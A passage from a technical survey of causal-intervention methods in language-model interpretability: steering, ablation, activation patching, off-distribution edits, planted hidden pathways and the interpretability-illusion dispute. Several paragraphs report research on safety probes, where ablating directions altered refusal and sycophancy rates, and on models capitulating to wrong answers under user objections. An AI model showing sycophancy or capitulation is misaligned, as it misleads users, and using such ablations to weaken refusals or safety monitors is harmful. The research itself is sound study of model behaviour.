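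Suppose the two-entry activation gains a third entry that holds an exact copy of the concept, so that h = (s + n, n, s). A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) reads the concept perfectly. If the rest of the model uses only the first entry, steering along this probe does nothing at any dose, because the direction lies in the null space, the set of directions in which changing the activation does not affect the next computation. This null result shows that the model does not use this copy, but the output still depends on the concept through the first entry. Tucker and colleagues' first null result on the question-answering BERT seems to have been open to a similar misreading, that the model does not use the concept at all.

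Few directions in a large network are likely to have exactly zero effect, but Shafran and Geva's measurements suggest that many have very little. A researcher can check for this before steering by calculating the direction's capacity. If capacity is low, a null result provides little evidence about the concept. If capacity is high but alignment is low, steering changes the output in some other way, which a test that counts only the concept's words will miss.

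Another useful check is whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation with one from another run. Jayabahu did this in the secret-bit game and flipped the answer every time. So the model uses information at the patched site, even though steering along the truth probe did little. The patch replaces the user's role and the planned answer along with the true bit, so it does not show which information matters.

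Redundancy creates a harder problem when the model uses every copy. Mueller illustrates it with a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have been enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one cause at a time would make it seem that neither rock mattered.

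In a neural network, two neurons might each be able to push a third close to its maximum. With both active, removing either one barely changes the third neuron, so a researcher who tests them one by one would miss both. A related case is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a second would produce it if the first were absent. Researchers have found attention heads that take over in this way when others are removed. If the backup head compensates only in part, removing the main head still has some effect, but the backup's role becomes visible only after the main head is removed.

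Mueller recommends varying the data and testing components both individually and in combination. Testing every combination is impossible in a large model, so he suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set of components step by step. He also noted in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of the same effect usually add up, in which case each has a measurable effect of its own. After a null result, redundancy is therefore still a hypothesis to test.

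### Adding a direction and removing it

Mueller also recommends removing a component when it is active and adding it when it is not. Adding a direction tests whether more of it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and ablating it tests whether its presence is necessary. The two tests can give conflicting results, as they do in three simple models. Two of these models hold two copies of a concept, and the third has a hidden pathway.

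| How the model works | Adding the direction for one copy | Ablating that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | Output changes | No change |
| Both copies are required | No change | Output changes |
| Direction affects only a hidden pathway | Output changes at a high dose | No change |

The models in the top and bottom rows give the same pair of results, although one uses the concept on every input and the other never does. If adding a direction works but ablating it does not, the researcher still has to find out whether a second copy exists. If both work, the case for a real mechanism is stronger, but the ablation still needs the random-direction control that Elazar and colleagues used.

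An independent researcher ran both tests on safety probes, which monitor models for unwanted behaviour, and posted the results on an online forum in 2026. The probes covered refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. Steering against the probe directions reduced the behaviour steadily as the dose increased, but ablation gave mixed results. In Gemma-2, ablating the logistic-regression direction for refusal reduced refusals, while ablating the mean difference raised them by 3 percentage points. In Llama-3, sycophancy fell when the mean difference was ablated, but ablating the logistic-regression direction had no detectable effect.

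Successful steering did not predict successful ablation, and neither way of finding a direction was reliably better. In Gemma-2, part of the problem was that the mean difference included variation unrelated to refusal. When the researcher removed the largest source of variation within each class and recomputed the mean difference, ablating the new direction cut refusals by 17 points. The forum post goes too far in treating a failed ablation as proof that the model was not using the direction, since a second copy or a later layer can make up for the loss.

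An unchanged output is meaningful only if the ablation removed the information. Jayabahu checked this by training a new probe on the ablated activations. After one direction was removed, the new probe still recovered the secret bit perfectly. In layer 32, removing two to eight directions lowered its score to about 0.6, still slightly above the 0.58 that probes trained on shuffled labels could reach. In layer 24, the score never fell below 0.91. The model's answers hardly changed in any of these tests. Since the bit was always at least partly recoverable, Jayabahu drew no conclusion about whether the model uses it.

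In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) did change behaviour by ablation, but in only one of three models. They studied capitulation, where a model answers a trivia question correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user objects. For each model, they took the mean difference in activations between conversations where it switched and conversations about the same question where it kept its answer. They then removed this direction at every layer and tested the model on new questions.

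| Model | Probe's AUROC | Switched to a wrong answer before ablation | Change after ablation, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Ablation had a clear effect only for the direction that detected capitulation best. It reduced switching by about a quarter, so most of the behaviour did not depend on that direction. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, rather than its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction affects the model's behaviour. In the smallest model, the direction was statistically significant, but ablating it had no detectable effect.

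Three models are too few to establish such a rule, especially since they differ in size and family as well as in AUROC. The interval for the smallest model also includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction may matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The interval for Llama excludes an effect of that size, but the software used for the ablation made Llama fall into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations, with and without the ablation. Jayabahu's truth probe also had only a weak effect on behaviour, despite its perfect AUROC.

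The direction in Qwen2.5-7B may partly reflect the wording of the objections. Aamir and Bin Adil used four kinds of objection, such as an appeal to an expert or an expression of distress, and asked each question once with each kind, so conversations about the same question that had different outcomes also had different kinds of objection. When they computed a separate direction for each kind, the four were positively correlated, which suggests that wording is not the whole explanation. Their control for general disturbance was the ablation in the smallest model, but removing a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B would have been a closer comparison. They did not try adding the direction, so it is unknown whether that would be enough to make the model give in.

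## Edits that leave the model's usual range of activations

When steering has no effect, a researcher can increase its strength, but a stronger edit is more likely to produce an activation that no ordinary input would. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how far common edits stray from a model's natural activations and asked when this undermines researchers' conclusions. They note that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. But an edit can leave the natural range even if it only recombines parts of ordinary activations.

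### Swapping parts of ordinary activations

Suppose a model's activations have two entries and fill a disc of radius r around zero. One input produces (r, 0) and another produces (0, r). Patching the first entry of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2,

so it lies 41% farther out than the edge of the disc. The model produces each of these values on ordinary inputs, but never both together.

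Most swaps do less damage than this worst case. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc, a random swap lands outside it with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9%.

Grant and colleagues also prove that if patching single entries between activations in a set never produces an activation outside it, the set must contain every combination of the values its entries take. To see why, let t₁ be any value that the first entry takes, t₂ any value that the second takes, and so on. We can start from an activation whose first entry is t₁, patch in t₂ from another activation, then t₃, and so on. If every patch stays in the set, then the set contains (t₁, t₂, …). A convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which subspace to patch, rotates the activation before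 swapping entries, so the same result applies to the rotated entries.

The entries of real activations vary together, so real activations probably don't cover every combination of the values each entry can take. In the two-entry example, where h = (s + n, n), ordinary activations lie on two parallel lines, h₁ − h₂ = 1 and h₁ − h₂ = −1. Patching in the first entry from another review almost always moves the activation off both lines, because the two reviews have different noise. The activation typically misses by only about 0.1, which doesn't affect a model that uses the sign of h₁. A strict test would therefore classify nearly every patch as off-distribution, including many harmless ones.

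### Measuring the shift

To measure how far edits move activations in practice, Grant and colleagues used Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). This is the smallest average distance by which one must move the activations in one set to turn it into another:

EMD = min Σ γᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − ĥⱼ‖.

Here γᵢⱼ is the share of the total that moves from natural activation hᵢ to edited activation ĥⱼ, and the minimum is over all ways of matching the two sets. If the natural activations are 0 and 2 and the edited ones are 1 and 3, moving 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 gives the minimum, so the EMD is 1.

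Two samples of ordinary activations also differ somewhat. Grant and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline, the EMD between the original activations and the natural activations that a perfect edit would have produced. Without this baseline, an edit that gave every unfavourable review an activation typical of favourable reviews would count as a shift, even though each edited activation was natural.

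They applied the measure to three methods:

- For mean differences, they repeated an experiment by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt on how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity. They added mean-difference vectors to activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer.
- For sparse autoencoders, they took 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model and replaced each with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
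- For DAS, they used an experiment from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, in which the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca says whether a price falls between two limits.

All three methods shifted activations away from the natural distribution, even autoencoder reconstruction, which is supposed to leave the activation unchanged. The DAS result shows that an edit can produce the predicted behaviour and still cause this shift. In the original experiment, swapping the subspace for "the price is above the lower limit" produced the predicted answer at least 85% of the time, the rate at which Alpaca solved the task without intervention.

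EMD is an imperfect warning sign because it gives every direction equal weight, including those that have no effect on later layers. It also averages over many edits, so it can hide a few extreme ones. Grant and colleagues noticed that it did not always agree with how separate the natural and edited activations looked in plots.

### When leaving the natural range is harmless

The behavioural null space contains every shift that leaves the output the same when added to any of the activations under study. In a conference talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that multiplies the activation by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to any activation changes the layer's two outputs by 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0. A ReLU unit's output also stays the same when its input changes from one negative value to another.

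In the two-entry example, the noise varies along the direction (1, 1). Moving the activation five steps in that direction turns (1, 0) into (6, 5), which no ordinary input would produce, but a model that computes h₁ − h₂ still gets 1. If the model also contains the hidden unit ReLU(h₂ − 0.5), that unit's output rises from 0 to 4.5. Whether a shift is harmless therefore depends on everything that later layers do with the activation.

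An edit outside the null space can also be harmless if it stays on the right side of the model's decision boundaries. Suppose a later layer uses only the sign of one entry, which is about 1 for short favourable reviews and about 3 for long ones. Patching the value from a short review into a long one creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the sign and the output stay the same. Grant and colleagues argue that such an edit does not undermine a claim about which directions the model uses, because the model responds only to which side of the boundary the value is on.

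### A circuit with a hidden unit

A shift is harmful to a claim about the model's mechanism if it produces the expected output through a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit in which a mean difference does this. It takes an activation with four entries and passes it to three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

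The circuit adds the three outputs and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive. Natural inputs produce only four activations, two in each class. The class averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the result of adding this difference to each class-B activation.

| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
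|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit turns both class-B states into class A, a 100% success rate. But edited B₁ gets its whole score from unit 3, which no natural input activates. The researcher would have changed the decision through a part of the circuit that normally plays no role in it.

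Grant and colleagues conclude that the mean difference crosses the boundary only by activating this hidden pathway. That is true of B₁ but not of B₂, where unit 3 stays off and the score comes from unit 1, the same unit that identifies A₁. Edited B₂ gives the same three outputs as A₁, so everything computed after these units would be the same for both. However, edited B₂ keeps a fourth entry of 0.5 from class B, where both natural class-A states have a zero. Without it, unit 1 would be exactly at its threshold and output zero.

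Averaging causes the problem because the mean difference moves activations toward the average of two quite different class-A states, an average that no input produces. Adding A₁ − B₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) to B₁ would instead produce A₁ exactly.

### What the projection check shows

To test whether the effect depended on leaving the manifold, Grant and colleagues project the edited activation onto the convex hull of class A (the smallest convex region that contains its natural activations) and run the circuit again. Class A has only two states, so the hull is the line segment between them, with points (t, 1 − t, 1, 0) for t between 0 and 1. For both edited states, the nearest point on the segment is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The circuit gives the midpoint a score of zero, so the edit no longer produces class A. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the manifold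 and not from a mechanism within it.

But the projection also removes the effect for B₂, which never used the hidden unit. The midpoint is a poor stand-in for the manifold because no input produces it and it is the only point on the segment that the circuit does not assign to class A. Along the segment, unit 1 outputs ReLU(0.5t − 0.25), unit 2 outputs ReLU(0.5 − t) and unit 3 outputs zero, so the score is positive everywhere except at t = 0.5. The projection sends both edited states to this midpoint, so the loss of the effect partly reflects the choice of projection.

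Moving each edited state to the nearest natural class-A activation would be no better. A₁ and A₂ are equally close, and the circuit assigns both to class A, so the edit would pass the check however it worked.

An algorithm in the paper's appendix tests the removed part of the edit separately. It adds that part to various natural activations and labels the divergence harmful if any output changes by more than a chosen tolerance. Here the removed part is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for B₁ and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for B₂. Adding either one to A₁ raises its score from 0.25 to 0.5, so with a tolerance below 0.25 the algorithm labels both edits harmful. The labels are correct in that the off-manifold part of each edit affects the output, but they do not show which edit used the hidden unit.

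Switching off unit 3 answers that question directly. The score for edited B₁ falls from 0.5 to 0, while the score for edited B₂ stays at 0.25. Grant and colleagues mention a similar safeguard, checking which ReLU units an edit turns on. This is easy in a circuit with three units, but a language model has far more, and many of the units an edit turns on may not affect the result.

### Changes that show only in other contexts

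An edit may also appear to work in every test a researcher runs and have a different effect elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To demonstrate it, they extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. The scores for the three classes are now

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B: 0.25
- C: unit 3 + c − 1

The circuit chooses the letter with the highest score, or the earlier letter if there is a tie. Edited B₁ scores 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and c − 0.5 for C. If the researcher tests it with c = 0, the circuit chooses A, as intended. With c = 1, the score for C rises to 0.5 and the circuit chooses C. No natural activation would lead to C in that context, because unit 3 would be off and C would score 0. Natural activations lead to C only when c is above 1.25, whereas edited B₁ leads to C whenever c is above 0.75.

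Researchers cannot rule out such changes, because they would have to test every possible context. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far edits diverge outside the null space and testing the edits in varied contexts.

Shih and colleagues ran a test of this kind on function vectors, the averaged attention-head outputs that worked only at many times the size of a natural change. They kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The steering effect did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed tied to the original label. So the vector did not simply push the model toward the correct answer, although the original test alone was consistent with that.

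*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of why merged models fail, explicitly follows the advice from Grant and colleagues. It applies the same edit at five depths, on three kinds of prompt and for two pairs of tasks, and finds that the effect varies systematically with the edit's direction. The paper argues that an artefact from a hidden pathway would appear in one setting and vanish or reverse arbitrarily in others. This is too optimistic, because a hidden pathway can also respond systematically. In the circuit above, unit 3 turns on every time a researcher adds the mean difference to B₁, and its output grows steadily with the amount added.

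Reports of divergence should also compare it with the natural variation between activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares edited activations in Gemma 3 with the unedited ones and finds that their cosine similarity always exceeds 0.99. The paper describes this as well within natural variation. But 95% of pairs of natural activations had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. The lengths of the edited activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times the original, which is within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Edits at the next token position caused a similar shift but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disturbance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the effect, though a hidden pathway that starts at the first of these positions is still possible.

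### Planting hidden pathways in real models

It is hard to evaluate a test for edits that work through hidden pathways, because nobody knows in advance which edits to a real model do so. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a chosen direction. They set the threshold b above the highest value of u·x on any of their prompts, so the unit stayed off unless an edit pushed u·x beyond its usual range.

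They then ran about 1.4 million edits, including whole-state patching, mean differences and DAS, on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence about, for example, a king. After each successful edit, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped back, the edit had worked through the wrong mechanism.

Distance from the natural activations was a poor guide to which successful edits worked by the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen measured distance both to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through nearby ones. On the pronoun task, AUROCs ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, below chance, so edits that worked by the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than edits that worked by the right one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the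 model's own mechanism often needs a larger edit. On subject-verb agreement, the AUROCs never exceeded 0.62. The AUROC for the algorithm from Grant and colleagues ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, depending on the model, the task and the kind of pathway.

A test further downstream did much better. Liu and Chen reran each edited computation while holding every later MLP neuron within its range on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. In the ReLU circuit, this means holding unit 3 at zero. The test had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways drove individual neurons out of range. Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check because those pathways have exactly the property the test is designed to detect.

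The harder case is a pathway in which every neuron stays within its range but the combination is unnatural. In the three larger models, AUROCs for these pathways fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before applying the limits raised most scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but Qwen's score on the pronoun task was only 0.48.

Grant and colleagues give a simple example of such a combination. Suppose a model decides by the sign of

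y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄,

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so that the first two terms cancel and only h₃ and h₄ matter. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Patching only the second entry from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y = −1. The output now matches the source of the patch, which seems to confirm that h₂ carries the decision. Every entry has a value that it takes naturally, so limiting each one to its range would not reveal the problem. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

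Methods that search for an effective edit are especially likely to find hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that drove neurons out of their usual range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mostly from those pathways. For subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in one GPT-2 test to 76% in one Qwen test. DAS learns only from whether the output changes as intended, so its training doesn't favour the model's own mechanism over an easier route.

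In unmodified models, the same downstream test found few successes that seemed to depend on out-of-range neurons. When Liu and Chen held the neurons within range, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task lost more than a typical natural preference. This was true for ordinary patching, DAS, and mean differences at up to five times their natural size. The exception was a version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the direction it would normally choose or the main directions in which activations vary. About 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement seemed to depend on out-of-range neurons.

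The low figure is good evidence against hidden pathways that drive neurons out of their usual range, in simple grammatical tasks and models of up to 7 billion parameters. At the same threshold, the test caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when planted pathways drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention. Researchers disagree about how often patching succeeds through dormant directions, which do not vary on ordinary inputs.

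Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to DAS training to keep edited activations closer to natural ones. They caution that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

### Harm depends on the claim

In their talk, Grant and colleagues contrast two claims a researcher might make after a successful edit, "we have found *a* computational pathway that does X" and "we have found *the* computational pathway that does X". Edited B₁ supports only the first claim, because unit 3 can make the circuit output class A, but the circuit never uses unit 3 on natural inputs.

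The first claim may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model. A steering vector that reliably stops a model from insulting users is useful even if it works through neurons that are otherwise inactive, as long as it also works in the contexts where the model will run. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested show what the models can be made to do, but vectors that work only at an unnatural size are weak evidence about how the models normally translate words or form the past tense.

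Even a shift in the null space can be harmful to a sufficiently detailed claim. Adding (1, 1) to the input of a layer whose matrix has rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) leaves the layer's output unchanged, but it changes every product of a weight and an activation that is summed to give that output. The edit is therefore harmless to a claim about what the layer computes but may harm one about how its parts contribute. For this reason, Grant and colleagues doubt that any list of harmless shifts could hold for every claim, and they acknowledge that they have no general method for identifying the harmful ones.

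## The dispute over dormant directions

Liu and Chen built their hidden pathways by hand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that ordinary language models already contain something similar in many of their MLP layers. Patching along one well-chosen direction in such a layer can make the model behave as if a concept had changed, even though the layer normally does nothing with that concept. They called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepted that such directions are common but rejected the name, seeing the directions as simple facts about how networks represent information. Their positions were close, and Geiger had helped write parts of the original paper. Barez and colleagues list him as one of its authors.

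### How two inert directions work together

Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces an activation h with

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h′ is the activation from the other run. The patch reads how much the two activations differ along v, then moves h by that amount along v. The reading can come from one part of v and the effect from another.

A direction is causally disconnected if it lies in the null space of everything downstream, so that moving an activation along it by any amount leaves the output unchanged. A direction is dormant if replacing the activation's component along it with the component from another ordinary input barely changes the output, but setting that component to some other value would change the output substantially.

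Suppose two prompts differ by D along a disconnected direction and have the same value along a dormant direction perpendicular to it. Patching along the disconnected direction moves the activation by D, but this doesn't affect later layers. Patching along the dormant direction does nothing, because the two runs don't differ there. Now let v be the sum of the two directions, divided by √2 to give it length 1. The prompts differ by D/√2 along v, so the patch moves the activation by D/√2 along v, which is D/2 along each of the two directions. The movement along the dormant direction affects later layers. If v lies at an angle α to the disconnected direction, the patch moves the activation by D cos α sin α along the dormant one, which is greatest at 45°, when the mix is equal.

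### The toy network

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. It multiplies x by w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden numbers and then takes their dot product with w₂ = (0, 2, 1):

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The output does not depend on h₁, so that direction is disconnected. The h₂ direction is dormant because h₂ is always zero but would affect the output if it were nonzero. The h₃ direction seems to carry the signal. Replacing h₃ with its value from a run on x′ gives (x, 0, x′), and the output becomes x′.

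Now patch from x′ into x along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the equal mix of h₁ and h₂:

1. The two activations differ by (x′ − x, 0, x′ − x).
2. The difference along v is (x′ − x)/√2.
3. Moving h by that amount along v adds (x′ − x)/2 to both h₁ and h₂.
4. The patched activation is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x).
5. The output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the patched activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The patch does not change h₃, which still holds the old input. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that v carries x just as h₃ does.

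### Name positions in GPT-2 small

The experiment that started the dispute used GPT-2 small and unfinished sentences about two people. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave some milk to", the model should predict "Mary". An earlier study by Kevin Wang and others had traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) write a signal at the last word that indicates whether to avoid the first or the second name. Heads in later layers, called name movers, use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

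Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, with the aim of making the model answer "John". To score a patch, they compared the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference between two logits, before and after it:

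fractional logit-difference decrease = 1 − (difference after / difference before).

A score of 0% means no change, 100% means that the model assigns both names equal probability, and anything higher means that it assigns the wrong name a higher probability. They also recorded interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicted the wrong name.

Researchers split each direction in two to see how it worked. The MLP in GPT-2 small multiplies 3,072 hidden numbers by a matrix to produce 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on later layers. These dimensions make up the matrix's null space, and the directions at right angles to all of them make up its row space. Every direction is the sum of a null-space part and a row-space part, and the row-space test patches along the row-space part alone. If the direction carries a signal the model uses,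 the effect should survive. If the patch was reading the concept from dimensions that later layers ignore, most of the effect should disappear.

| Patched part | Logit-difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
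| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, while patching one direction inside the layer removed nearly half of that preference. Most of the single direction's effect depended on its null-space part, which does nothing by itself. The null-space part also separated the two kinds of sentence much better than the row-space part did, as the theory predicts.

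By contrast, Makelov and colleagues judged the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation. It lost little of its effect when they removed its null-space part. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, and only the heads known to produce the position signal wrote different values along it for the two kinds of sentence. The test is less clear-cut here, because every direction in the residual stream can be read by at least one later component. They approximated the row space with the 192 dimensions that three name movers read. Other heads can read the remaining dimensions, which may be why the "null-space" part still had an effect of 13.9%.

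Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a learned direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they patched only the direction's row-space part, or the whole layer. This may explain why ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP layer's output weights, works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. They showed that, in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is close to an edit along one direction. When they removed that direction's null-space part, the edit achieved less than a thousandth of the possible gain in the new answer's probability.

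### The reply

Wu and colleagues first applied the row-space test to the toy network's plainly correct direction, (0, 0, 1). The row space of w₂ contains only multiples of (0, 2, 1), so (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). They then patched using only the row-space part. Its dot product with the difference in activations is 0.2(x′ − x), and adding that multiple of it changes the output by the same amount, because w₂·(0, 0.4, 0.2) = 1. This is 80% less than the effect of patching along the full direction, so the correct direction would count as an illusion under the test.

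The 80% figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and according to a footnote in the reply, the original code does rescale the parts. Rescaling restores the whole effect, rather than making the loss larger as the footnote claims. The rescaled row-space part is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it picks up (x′ − x)/√5 and multiplies that by √5, which gives the full x′ − x.

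Rescaling does not fix the test in the toy network. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps all of its effect after rescaling. Without rescaling it keeps 40%, twice as much as the correct direction (0, 0, 1), so the test fails to single out the correct direction either way. Because the network has only one output, the row-space parts of all directions differ only in length. An MLP with 768 outputs has a much larger row space, so the test can distinguish directions there, as the difference between 13.5% and 127.5% suggests. Even then, the result is evidence to weigh with the rest and does not define an illusion.

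The broader objection does not depend on the 80% figure. Some of the variation that inputs cause in activations will fall in the null space of the next computation, so a direction that faithfully carries a concept can lie partly in that null space. Wu and colleagues point out that this also happens with ordinary activation patching, which researchers do not usually call an illusion.

Their other main objection is that the MLP result was too weak to mislead anyone. The learned direction had an interchange accuracy of 4.2%, while GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They routinely saw values around 85% in their own work on Alpaca. They read 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also distrust the logit-difference score. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50%, yet the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

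That example is far from the actual experiment, where the model started out preferring the right name by a factor of about 33. A 46.7% decrease in the logit difference reduces that factor to about 6.5, so the output changes but the model still prefers the right name. Makelov and colleagues argue that we should not expect a single component to change the answer alone, since four heads write the position signal and three heads do most of the reading. The reply by Wu and colleagues gives some support for this. When they trained DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, interchange accuracy was 0% for every head, including the two they consider most important. Judged by interchange accuracy alone, none of these heads would contain relevant structure either.

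The reply is more persuasive on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction could return the other run's answer and would probably not work for any other fact. The name-position direction does not have this weakness, because Makelov and colleagues tested it on names, objects and sentence templates not used in training.

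### The choice of basis

The toy network's three hidden numbers are only one way to describe its activations. Rotating the axes gives another network that does exactly the same thing, and Makelov and colleagues work out a rotation in which the "illusory" direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the first axis. The weights become:

| | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden | 0.71 | −1.22 | 0 |
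| Hidden to output | 1.41 | 0 | 1.73 |

The first axis now carries the signal from input to output. The second varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the third is always zero. In this description, (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the faithful direction. The original h₃ direction has no component along the first axis, so it is now a mix of the disconnected second axis and the dormant third. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this example.

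Wu and colleagues draw a further lesson from a different rotation, in which the network computes

y = x − x + x.

Changing either the first x or the last one to x′ gives x′. They compare this to a program that copies its input in two ways, so that two explanations of the same network are both correct.

In fact there are infinitely many. Patching along any direction v = (v₁, v₂, v₃) of length 1 changes the output by

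(v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃)(x′ − x).

The first bracket measures how strongly the activation along v depends on the input, and the second measures how strongly the output responds to changes along v. The patch makes the output exactly x′ whenever their product is 1. This holds for (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction along which ordinary activations vary, and (0, 2, 1)/√5, the direction to which the output responds. Only (1, 0, 1)/√2 always leaves the activation in a state the network could produce. Even the "correct" patch, along (0, 0, 1), gives (x, 0, x′), in which h₁ and h₃ differ.

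Small trained networks have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched for explanations by trying to match the steps of two possible algorithms to parts of the network. They found 159 matches that passed every interchange test, including at least one for each algorithm. Such searches usually found more explanations in larger networks, and under 2% of the networks they trained had exactly one match.

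Méloux and colleagues think the dispute about illusions goes away once each side states what it wants from an explanation. If the aim is to predict and control a model's behaviour, any explanation that passes the tests will do. But this does not settle whether the MLP in layer 8 helps GPT-2 small choose a name on ordinary inputs, which is what Makelov and colleagues were asking.

### Why whole components might still come first

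If any rotation is allowed, the name-position direction in the MLP could also count as faithful. The layer might contain two strong position signals that normally cancel each other, and the patch might change only one of them. Patching the whole layer would then have almost no effect, as Makelov and colleagues observed. They accept that their experiments do not rule this out, but give several reasons to think it unlikely.

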